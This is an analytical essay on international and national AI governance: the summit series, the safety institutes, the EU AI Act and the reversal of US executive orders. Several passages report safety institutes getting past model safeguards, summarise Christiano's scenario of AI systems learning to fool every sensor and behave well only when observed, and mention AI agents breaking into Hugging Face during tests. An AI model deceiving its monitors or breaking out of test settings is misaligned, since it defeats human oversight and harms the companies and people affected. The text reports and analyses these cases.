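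In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, such as a model that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. China attended but did not sign. Governments had not agreed on any thresholds by the Paris summit, the natural occasion to announce them.

At the Paris summit, the focus shifted to investment. On the eve of the summit, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of planned spending on AI in France, most of it private. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, then announced a plan to mobilize €200 billion across Europe. The American vice president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety, and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry.

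The United States and Britain both refused to sign the Paris statement, but they gave different reasons. Vance objected to heavy regulation, especially by Europeans. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security. Critics suspected that Britain was really trying to please the new American administration, which Downing Street denied.

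The United States did sign the declaration in New Delhi a year later, though its delegation leader, Michael Kratsios, said at the same summit that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI. Signing was compatible with that position because the declaration required so little. It has almost nothing in common with the fictional Delhi Accords except the city. Several developers also made new voluntary promises to share statistics on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages, and Indian ministers counted more than $200 billion in investment pledges.

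A binding AI treaty exists outside the summit series. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed it that day. It deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It doesn't cover national security or limit how powerful an AI system anyone may build, so it is not the kind of treaty Shulman was considering.

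### What became of the Seoul commitments

The most specific promises came from companies. In Seoul, sixteen of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, describing what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level.

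METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025. Ten of them were among the sixteen original signatories. The other six signatories, including Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu, were not on METR's list. xAI had published only a draft by the deadline. It promised a revised version within three months but took about six.

Three of the ten frameworks cannot be credited to Seoul, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published theirs. Most of the other seven appeared in the last days before the Paris summit, which is good evidence that a public deadline can get companies to write something down, even without a penalty.

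It is harder to establish whether companies followed their frameworks. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promises because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without the usual safety documentation, which came weeks later. Google said it was meeting its commitments. Anthropic's framework did affect a product, though the framework predated the Seoul summit. In May 2025, the company added stricter safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it couldn't rule out that the model would give meaningful help to someone making a weapon of mass destruction.

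Of the companies' promises, the one to hold back a dangerous model would matter most in a race, but it is nearly impossible to check from outside because each company chooses its own threshold, does most of the measuring and can revise the framework. In the terms of the race model, each company promised a minimum value of *s* that it sets itself.

### The safety institutes

Britain's AI Safety Institute grew out of the taskforce of April 2023, and Rishi Sunak announced it shortly before the Bletchley summit. The institute recruited from AI companies and universities and had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. The US Commerce Department put its own institute inside NIST, a standards agency with no tradition of enforcement. Neither institute had the power to demand a model, see a company's internal records or stop a release.

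Access therefore depended on the companies' goodwill, and it came slowly. In April 2024, five months after Bletchley, Politico reported that most of the leading companies had not let the British institute test models before release. In June, Anthropic gave the institute early access to a model. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute, and late in the year the two institutes jointly tested new models from both companies before launch.

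The safety institutes tested whether a model could help with biological research, hacking and software development, and how easily people could get around its safeguards. In most of the American institute's tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, known tricks defeated the built-in safeguards. The model went on sale anyway, and some of the findings were published. By the end of 2025 the British institute had tested more than 30 models and had found a way past the safeguards of every one it attacked, though it reported that this now took several hours instead of minutes with some newer models. By its account, some developers had used such results to fix their safeguards.

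Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, three days after the Paris summit. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The institute had done relatively little on either before, so its work changed little.

In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. In a presentation, NIST staff (2025) described the center as industry's main government contact for testing. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the focus on evaluating models and said that Congress now had to provide enough resources and authority.

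Congress provided little of either. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's funding. The center lost one director within days in April 2026 and the next within months. By November it had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report there informally. Some critics feared political interference with the findings, while others thought being closer to the president might bring more money.

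The center has also acquired a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its current mandate, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still includes testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks under voluntary agreements. The center was founded partly to help countries manage a shared risk, but its mandate now also includes assessing rivals' systems and protecting American companies from "burdensome" foreign regulation. According to NIST, it evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026.

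In August 2026, the White House finished a separate framework, also voluntary, for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). CBS News reported in September that the administration had not released the text, so outsiders could not judge what companies had agreed to (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

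Britain has more money and staff, but its institute's access to models is fragile because most of the models it wants to test are American. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported in October that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers not to share new models with the British institute before release. The administration then withdrew the request. The institute had no legal right to the models, so it had no legal grounds to object and depended on the administration to reverse its decision.

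The institutes also formed a network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. It had ten members: the United States, Britain, the EU, Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. The members ran the same tests on the same models and compared results, partly to learn how much small differences in method matter. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from the network's name, which now refers to measurement, evaluation and science.

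China has never been a member of the network of institutes, although Chinese organisations set up a rough counterpart to them in early 2025. China's absence limits what the network can do about an arms race. Shulman and Armstrong were interested in agreements between rivals, but nearly all the network's members are American allies.

### Shared knowledge without restraint

I think the summits and safety institutes were a third outcome rather than a weak version of the cooperation that earlier writers hoped for. The participants kept racing while pooling some of what they learned about the risks. Even a feeble arms-control agreement makes at least one party give up something it would otherwise do, and it is hard to name a model that a company delayed or a project that a state abandoned because of a summit declaration.

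The safety institutes' work could still prove useful for a treaty. Inspectors would need agreed tests and people who know how to run them, and no government had either in 2022. But an institute can only test the models it receives. Checking that nobody is secretly training a model takes different powers, which no country has given its institute.

The main argument for the summits is this growth in knowledge. Bengio's report, published in January 2025 and again in February 2026, gave officials from about 30 countries a common account of the evidence. Governments also no longer have to get all their technical advice from companies, which might soften it when they are preparing to sell shares. In November 2026 the British institute told the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that current safety methods have "significant limitations", and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful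 systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Critics reply that the summits gave governments something to do instead of making rules. Sunak more or less proposed this himself a week before Bletchley, when he said Britain would not rush to regulate and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The institute was supposed to provide that understanding. Three years later, it has produced many test results, but Britain still has no AI law of its own.

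This criticism holds only if binding rules were likely without the summits. The summits did not prevent such rules in the EU, where the AI Act became law between the Seoul and Paris summits. In the United States, Congress was not close to passing a licensing law. The critics' best case is Britain, where the Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election. But the government's wish to attract investment and avoid a quarrel with Trump explains the delay there at least as well as the summits do. The summits probably gave ministers a respectable reason for waiting rather than causing the wait.

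### The Manchester Compact

By early 2026 the summit process seemed to be fading, at least as an effort on safety, even though attendance kept growing. Burnham then tried to revive it through the G20, a group of the largest economies. In September, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he wanted Britain to use its 2027 presidency of the group to act as an honest broker for a global agreement.

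On 30 November he gave it a name, the Manchester Compact, and four aims. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists them:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

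Burnham's main concern was AI that builds better AI without people, which older texts called an intelligence explosion. At Bletchley, Sunak's government had treated loss of control as one danger among several. Burnham also offered the British institute's expertise to other countries, and the institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The latest budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI and for cyber defences, including those of schools, hospitals and councils, so only part of the money can go to the institute.

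The money and the prime minister's attention are evidence that the process is not dying. Burnham spoke the week after a cyberattack on Britain's welfare ministry, and he said AI tools had enabled the attack. The timing suggests that incidents can restore interest that the summits had lost.

Like its predecessors, the proposal is weak because it names no penalty, and the G20 has no power to impose one. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) says Burnham hopes the members will sign it in November 2027. It also quotes Trump's view from September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Trump's task force has since demanded that companies report incidents, so his administration may accept the Compact's incident reporting more easily than outside checks. China's position could matter as much, and the G20 at least includes both countries,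 which the network of institutes does not.

Critics of the summits now have a new example. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that the government would seek an international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law at home, despite pressure from Parliament. If the talks last until the summit, the British institute will go another year able to test a frontier model only when its developer, and apparently Washington, agree.

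## Slow or absent law, and the EU's rules for general-purpose AI

Britain's wait for its own AI law is roughly what scenario writers would have expected of every government. In their stories, ordinary law (statutes, regulators and courts, as opposed to treaties or emergency takeovers) tends to be missing, too late or ineffective. These are separate claims, since a law can be passed in time and still have no effect. The European Union is the best test of all three. It proposed a general AI law in April 2021 and has been able to fine the developers of frontier models since August 2026.

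### Why law might come late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what people now call the *Collingridge dilemma*. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, businesses and habits have grown up around the technology, making it slow and expensive to change. For example, a city council could easily have restricted cars in 1905 but had no reason to, and by the time it had reasons in 1965, whole suburbs depended on cars.

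The *pacing problem* is that law changes more slowly than technology. Larry Downes, an American writer on technology and law, argued in 2009 that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change in small steps. GPT-4 appeared less than three years after GPT-3, whereas the EU took more than three years to turn its AI proposal into law.

The two problems have different remedies. Legislating faster would not solve Collingridge's dilemma, because a parliament still would not know what to write. It would do better with rules that are easy to revise. If a parliament knows what to write, it may still fall behind the technology, and would do better to hand the details to an agency that can act faster. Neither idea predicts how late a law will be, and Collingridge's is also a warning against legislating too early, when lawmakers are most likely to regulate the wrong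 thing.

### Rules that exist and still fail

Two AI researchers published stories in 2021 in which better or faster rules would probably not have been enough. Paul Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) assumes that "society handles AI more competently than I expect" and still ends in disaster. People train AI systems to produce results that people rate highly. As these systems take over more of the economy, some of them do things that look good at first but turn out badly, such as investing in a Ponzi scheme that the AI recognizes but its owners do not.

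People notice these failures and work hard to fix them by adding sensors, measurements and checks, each of which helps for a while. But AI does a growing share of all work, and human checking cannot keep up. Eventually the systems can deceive every sensor, and people cannot tell whether the world is going well or only appears to be. Even an honest, well-funded and quick regulator would be relying on measurements that the AI systems had learned to satisfy. Christiano did not think this was the most likely course. He guessed that the story was at about the 10th to 20th percentile for how hard alignment is, how well society copes and how badly things end.

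Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells stories in which humanity dies out without any single person or machine causing it. In one, companies adopt software that manages staff better than human managers do, and firms that don't adopt it lose business. The most automated firms increasingly trade with one another, until they form a production network that needs no human workers.

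In Critch's scenario, the law fails in two ways. The automated firms stop using banks because banks are too slow, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Competition law is based on harm to consumers, but consumers are getting cheap and plentiful goods. By the time people agree that the firms are working against them, they depend on the firms for basic needs. The firms then use up resources that people need and machines don't. Punishing any one firm would not have helped much, because a competitor would have replaced it. Critch calls a pattern like this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning that it would continue whichever firms took part.

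In both stories, passing a law is not enough. In Christiano's, the law needs evidence that an AI system cannot fake, and in Critch's, it has to cover what companies do to each other as well as what each one does alone.

### How general-purpose AI got into the AI Act

The Commission, the EU's executive, built its 2021 proposal around uses of AI. It proposed banning a few, such as social scoring, and putting strict conditions on others it classed as high-risk. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act*, its public guide to the law, include software that scores exams, sorts job applications or decides who gets a loan. The proposal set no duties for models without a particular use, although OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 since the previous year. This fits the difficulty Collingridge described, because the drafters knew how a hiring tool could affect an applicant but had little experience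 of a single model that people could use to screen applicants, do homework or hack computers.

The European Parliament and the member governments, which negotiate in the Council, added a chapter on general-purpose models, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) recounts. A Council draft from November 2021 mentioned such AI mainly to exclude it. In May 2022 France, then chairing the Council, proposed separate duties for its *providers*, the Act's term for companies that develop an AI system or model and put it on the market. The Future of Life Institute and other groups lobbied for this. The Council settled its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, so officials had done most of that work before the release. ChatGPT's success then made the chapter one of the most contested parts of the law, and in June 2023 Parliament asked for stricter duties.

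In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to remove the binding rules for general-purpose AI models. In a joint paper, they proposed mandatory codes of conduct, with no penalties at first, and argued that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. France and Germany each had a promising developer to protect, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. Opponents replied that if developers had no duties, the burden would fall on those who knew least about a model, such as a small firm that built a hiring tool on it and could not fix its faults.

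Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December, after about 36 hours of talks over three days. The binding duties survived, but the strictest would apply only to the most capable models, and developers of open models got exemptions. President Macron complained within days that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. A dispute about industrial policy had nearly removed the chapter, and the three governments involved understood the technology quite well.

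### Duties and the Code of Practice

Since 2 August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had four basic duties:

- Keep technical documentation for the authorities.
- Give companies that build on the model enough information to use it properly.
- Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- Publish a summary of the content used in training.

Developers who release their models openly under a free licence don't have to do the first two, unless the model poses *systemic risk*, meaning a risk that comes with the most capable models and could spread widely through the EU. The Act's preamble names chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Much of this list resembles the risks described in the scenarios.

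Providers of systemic-risk models must also test them, including by attacking them as an adversary would. They must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted it with comments from nearly a thousand participants, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety chapter, a company must state in advance how much risk it will accept and assess a model against that standard before release. If a model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, the company must submit its first report within five days.

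| Developer | Response to the Code in summer 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI | Signed all three chapters |
| xAI | Signed only the safety and security chapter |
| Meta | Refused, citing legal uncertainty and demands beyond the Act |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba | Did not sign |

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties still apply to companies that don't sign, so Meta has to show by other means that it complies. Signing gives limited protection, because following the Code doesn't create a legal presumption that a company has obeyed the Act. Only formal European standards can create that presumption, and European Parliament Research notes that by October 2026 the Commission had not asked anyone to write them for general-purpose models.

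Under the Code, as under the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own limits, but officials can now ask to see the evidence and can fine a company that gives a false answer or none.

### Working out the compute threshold

The Act presumes systemic risk if a model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of training data can check this with a rule of thumb:

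training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, each a word or part of a word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more.

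Meta's Llama 3.1, from July 2024, has a version with 405 billion parameters, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU's threshold, but well below the 10^26 at which Biden's 2023 order required reports. To stay under the EU's threshold, Meta would have had to stop training after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the data. Releasing the model openly doesn't exempt Meta from the documentation duties, because the model is above the threshold. Meta has until August 2027, three years after the release, to meet them because the model is an older one.

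| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, smaller version | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is a real example of the weakness Gwern described in fixed thresholds. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. It matched or beat the largest Llama 3.1 model on many tests with about a twelfth as much training compute.

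The drafters partly foresaw this. The Commission can revise the threshold, and it can also designate a model below it as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is harmless. The threshold therefore mainly helps the Commission decide which providers to question first.

### The digital omnibus

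The EU has had more trouble applying the Act's rules for high-risk uses than those for general-purpose models. In November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amending the Act before most of it applied. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, according to the law firm Shumaker's briefing *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the original high-risk rules would have started to apply.

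The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the omnibus as enacted, delays the rules for uses such as hiring and credit from August 2026 to December 2027. It also delays the rules for AI inside products that other safety laws already cover, such as lifts and medical devices, by a year, to August 2028. A system already on sale by the relevant date can stay on sale without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. This gives companies a reason to launch before that date and avoid significant design changes afterwards.

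The official reason for the delay was that the technical standards for companies to follow were unfinished. The Commission requested them in May 2023. European Parliament Research reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard in October 2026. National governments were late too. In March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission their contact point for enforcement, according to Gao Ya (高雅, 2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

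In the EU, the delay came after the legislature had finished, while committees and agencies did the work needed before anyone could comply with the law. The term "pacing problem" usually refers to delays in the legislature itself.

Although the omnibus was partly a retreat, it also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, from December 2026, and gave the Commission's AI Office sole supervision of more AI products. The office already had sole charge of general-purpose models, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that the proposed delay did not directly affect its powers over them. Critics who thought the Act too strict were also unhappy with the omnibus. Vera Lúcia Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argued that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, that the changes were "more cosmetic than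 real", and that Brussels had only given itself more time.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models carried no official penalty for their first year. The Commission gained the power to investigate, order corrections and impose fines only on 2 August 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). It can now demand documents, get access to models for testing, and require a company to reduce a risk. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine a company just for refusing to supply information.

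The EU has these powers, which the British and American institutes lack, but it has few people to use them. In the week before the powers took effect, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models, while *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) put the new team at 38. Britain's institute had more than 100 technical staff a year earlier. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

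The powers took effect just after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that OpenAI notified the EU of the break-in under the AI Act. According to Gao, Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through Parliament, nevertheless complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, and he urged the AI Office to be more active.

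On 24 August the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. Euractiv reported that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the requests as a change of approach. Mätzler's firm represents providers in dealings with the office and had found it very cooperative until then.

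By early October the Commission had also demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The AI Office did so because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

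In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing its first formal cases, against OpenAI and Anthropic, and could open them that month, though the decision might slip into January (Faisal 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It had not yet fined anyone under these rules.

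The cases would not be easy to win. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents at all. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic meant their tests to stay isolated, but the models reached real companies, so each side can find support in that wording. The companies could also argue that the break-ins happened before the Commission had any power to fine them.

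### China's faster route

China had binding rules for generative AI two years before the EU's duties applied. Its internet regulator published a draft in April 2023 and issued the final measures with six other agencies in July, and they took effect on 15 August. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must use lawful training data, label generated images and video, and keep out content that threatens state power or departs from "core socialist values". Providers of services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms.

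Baidu showed its chatbot Ernie in March 2023, but under these rules it opened the chatbot to the general public only on 31 August, after the authorities had approved it. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had registered. Officials also softened some requirements. The draft would have required training data to be accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed, whereas the final version requires effective steps to improve the data's quality.

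China could move quickly because these administrative measures needed no vote in the legislature. The regulator was also extending an existing system, which included rules on synthetic images, voices and text dated 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release. So the pacing problem depends a good deal on how many people have to agree and whether an agency with the right powers exists. But the Chinese measures deal mostly with output shown to the public. They exempt research and internal use, where a model that its developers could not control would probably first appear.

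### Was the law late?

ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 is a convenient starting point for measuring how late laws were, since that is when a general-purpose model first reached a mass audience.

| Step | Date | Months from ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| EU proposal, without general-purpose models | April 2021 | 19 before |
| China's generative AI measures apply | August 2023 | 8 after |
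| EU duties for general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 32 after |
| The Commission can enforce those duties | August 2026 | 44 after |
| First main group of EU high-risk rules applies | December 2027 | 60 after |

China had binding law on advanced AI in 2023 and the EU had it in 2025, contrary to the claim that there would be none. The weaker claim, that law would trail the products by years, held for the EU but not for China. Both laws came early if measured from the first AI catastrophe, since none has happened. Most of the scenario writers cared about whether law would come in time for superintelligence, and it is too soon to judge that.

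### Does the law work?

The claim that law would be ineffective is still mostly unresolved. Developers have published policies, signed the Code and answered letters, which shows that the Act changes paperwork. Better evidence that the law is effective would be a model that a company delayed, altered or withdrew because of the Act. Outsiders would find such a case hard to recognize, because companies also delay models for commercial reasons.

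The Act avoids one of Critch's problems. The Commission doesn't have to prove that consumers are worse off, because a provider can break the law simply by failing to assess a risk. But the duties apply to each provider separately, and none covers what happens when thousands of automated companies deal mainly with each other. The Act also doesn't solve Christiano's problem. A provider has to test its model, but a model that performed well whenever it was observed would pass. The conditions in these stories don't exist yet, so neither story shows that the Act has failed.

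A more immediate weakness is that the EU's duties apply mainly to models on the market, so a company that uses a model only for internal work may fall largely outside them. In *AI 2027*, the most capable models spend months speeding up research inside the company before the public sees them. The Code's safety chapter partly covers this gap, since signatories agree to assess risks during development, but the Code is voluntary. How the Commission deals with two companies whose models did damage during tests will give the first indication of how far it thinks the Act applies to models that are still inside the company.

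## Lasting controls, and the reversal of US executive orders

The EU needed more than seven months and votes in two institutions to postpone part of its AI Act. Trump revoked Biden's executive order, the main US federal policy on frontier models, on his first day back in office, with one line in a long list of revocations. The order had lasted 448 days. Scenario writers had argued for years about whether governments would take advanced AI seriously, but they paid little attention to whether a government would continue to do so.

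### What the scenarios assume

In the last step of his 2013 case for optimism, Muehlhauser argues that safety measures would lead to a good outcome. This holds only if the measures are still in force when the dangerous system arrives, possibly decades later, and he does not address whether they would be.

Other texts describe growing government involvement. Cheng and Katzke of Convergence Analysis expected the US government to add controls as its concerns increased. In *AI 2027*, the White House gradually increases its control over the leading lab. In the slowdown ending, the sitting vice president wins the 2028 presidential election, so the people in charge never have to hand their controls to an opponent.

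Gwern came closer to depicting decay, because the Taipei Entente stays in force while its fixed threshold goes out of date. Krakovna made the related point that governments had dealt with SARS and still handled the next epidemic badly. Neither text depicts a new government that thinks the old one was wrong.

The most likely reason for the omission is that the stories cover short periods. Gwern's catastrophe takes about a month, and *AI 2027* reaches the split between its two endings within a single presidential term. If AI takes longer to arrive, governments have more time to learn, but their controls also have to survive more elections. If a control had, for example, a 30% chance of repeal at each presidential election, its chance of surviving three would be about 34% (0.7 cubed).

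A policy can weaken through repeal, non-enforcement or a change of purpose, and US policy since 2023 has examples of all three. Repeal is the most visible because it is signed and dated. In *non-enforcement*, a rule or promise stays on paper but nobody applies it, so it is hard to say when it stopped mattering. In a *change of purpose*, an institution keeps its staff and budget but works towards a different goal.

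### From promises to a legal duty

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House. They agreed to test new models before release, with outsiders taking part, for dangers such as help with hacking or biological weapons. They would also guard unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and develop ways to mark AI-generated images and sound. The promises covered only models more powerful than any then available. The companies said they would keep the promises until regulations on the same subjects came into force. Congress has passed no such law, so the promises should still apply.

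No one was responsible for checking whether companies kept their commitments. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies, including nine that had signed later, on public evidence that they were doing so. The companies averaged a little over half the available points overall, but 17% for securing model weights. A company may have good security and say little about it, so these scores partly measure openness. Early that year Anthropic removed a list of the commitments from its website, then said after press reports that it still stood by them.

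Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), turned part of this into law. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring developers of the most capable models to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected those weights and how the models performed in safety tests.

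The reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters that could perform 10^20 operations a second also had to report them. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days, but real training runs often get less than half the theoretical speed, so a month is more realistic. The order did not limit what anyone could train or release.

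Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense and collect information about it. He relied on a separate law on economic emergencies when he planned to make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models. The rest of the order mostly gave agencies tasks. NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for testing models, the Department of Energy had to build tools for detecting nuclear, chemical and biological dangers, and the Department of Homeland Security had to set up an advisory board.

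### What Trump revoked and what survived

Trump revoked Biden's AI order through item (ggg) of Executive Order 14148, which he signed on 20 January 2025, according to the notes in *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. The AI order was the 59th of 78 entries in a list that included orders on subjects such as immigration and climate.

Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Officials had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with that aim. They also had 180 days to write an action plan.

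The Trump administration published the AI Action Plan in July 2025, with more than 90 recommended actions. The administration's website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, describes a race for global dominance and groups the actions under innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. Most of the actions concern building and selling AI. Others involve testing frontier models for cyber and biological dangers and researching how models work and how to control them, but the plan placed no new duty on developers.

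By October 2024 the Biden White House had counted more than 100 finished tasks under the 2023 order. Revoking the order mainly affected work that needed continuing authority, because it couldn't undo reports that agencies had already published.

| Provision of the 2023 order | Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Guides to managing the risks of generative AI | Completed | NIST published them in July 2024 |
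| Report on AI and cybersecurity in finance | Completed | The Treasury published it in March 2024 |
| Reports on large training runs and clusters | Cancelled | Commerce proposed a permanent rule in September 2024 but never finished it |
| Reports on foreign customers of cloud companies | Cancelled | Commerce proposed a rule in January 2024 but never finished it |
| AI Safety and Security Board | Cancelled | Homeland Security dismissed the members of its advisory committees in January 2025 |
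| Rules for agencies' own use of AI | Continued under another name | New White House memos in April 2025 kept chief AI officers and safeguards for high-impact uses |
| Federal tests for dangerous abilities | Continued under another name | The renamed safety institute kept testing, and a 2026 order gave the National Security Agency (NSA) a larger part |
| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | Continued under another name | Trump ordered a replacement policy in May 2025 |

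Only the two unfinished rules bound companies. The reporting duty had taken effect temporarily by January 2024, when the White House announced that it had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers to report. The first released model that outside analysts estimated to exceed the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, xAI's Grok 3, came out in February 2025, four weeks after the revocation ended that duty.

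### Why the reversal was so easy

Congress had never put the policy into a statute, so Trump could end it without anyone's agreement. In July 2024 a Senate committee approved a bill that would have protected at least part of the policy by giving the safety institute a permanent legal basis, but Congress did not enact it before the session ended.

However, a law that stops a president from abolishing a control can still leave plenty of room to weaken it. The export controls on chips rest on a 2018 law and survived the change of president, but in the second half of 2025 Trump used the discretion that the law gives the executive to let Nvidia sell China more capable chips.

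The reporting duty also had a narrow legal basis. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, argued that Biden had stretched the Defense Production Act beyond its proper scope, because earlier presidents had used it for specific supply and production problems. No court ruled on the question. The narrow legal basis probably contributed little to the repeal, since a president can revoke a legally sound order as easily as a doubtful one. It mattered more in 2023, when it limited Biden to asking for information. A reporting duty is also easier to repeal than a pension, because few people lose anything when companies stop filing reports, while millions of people receive a pension.

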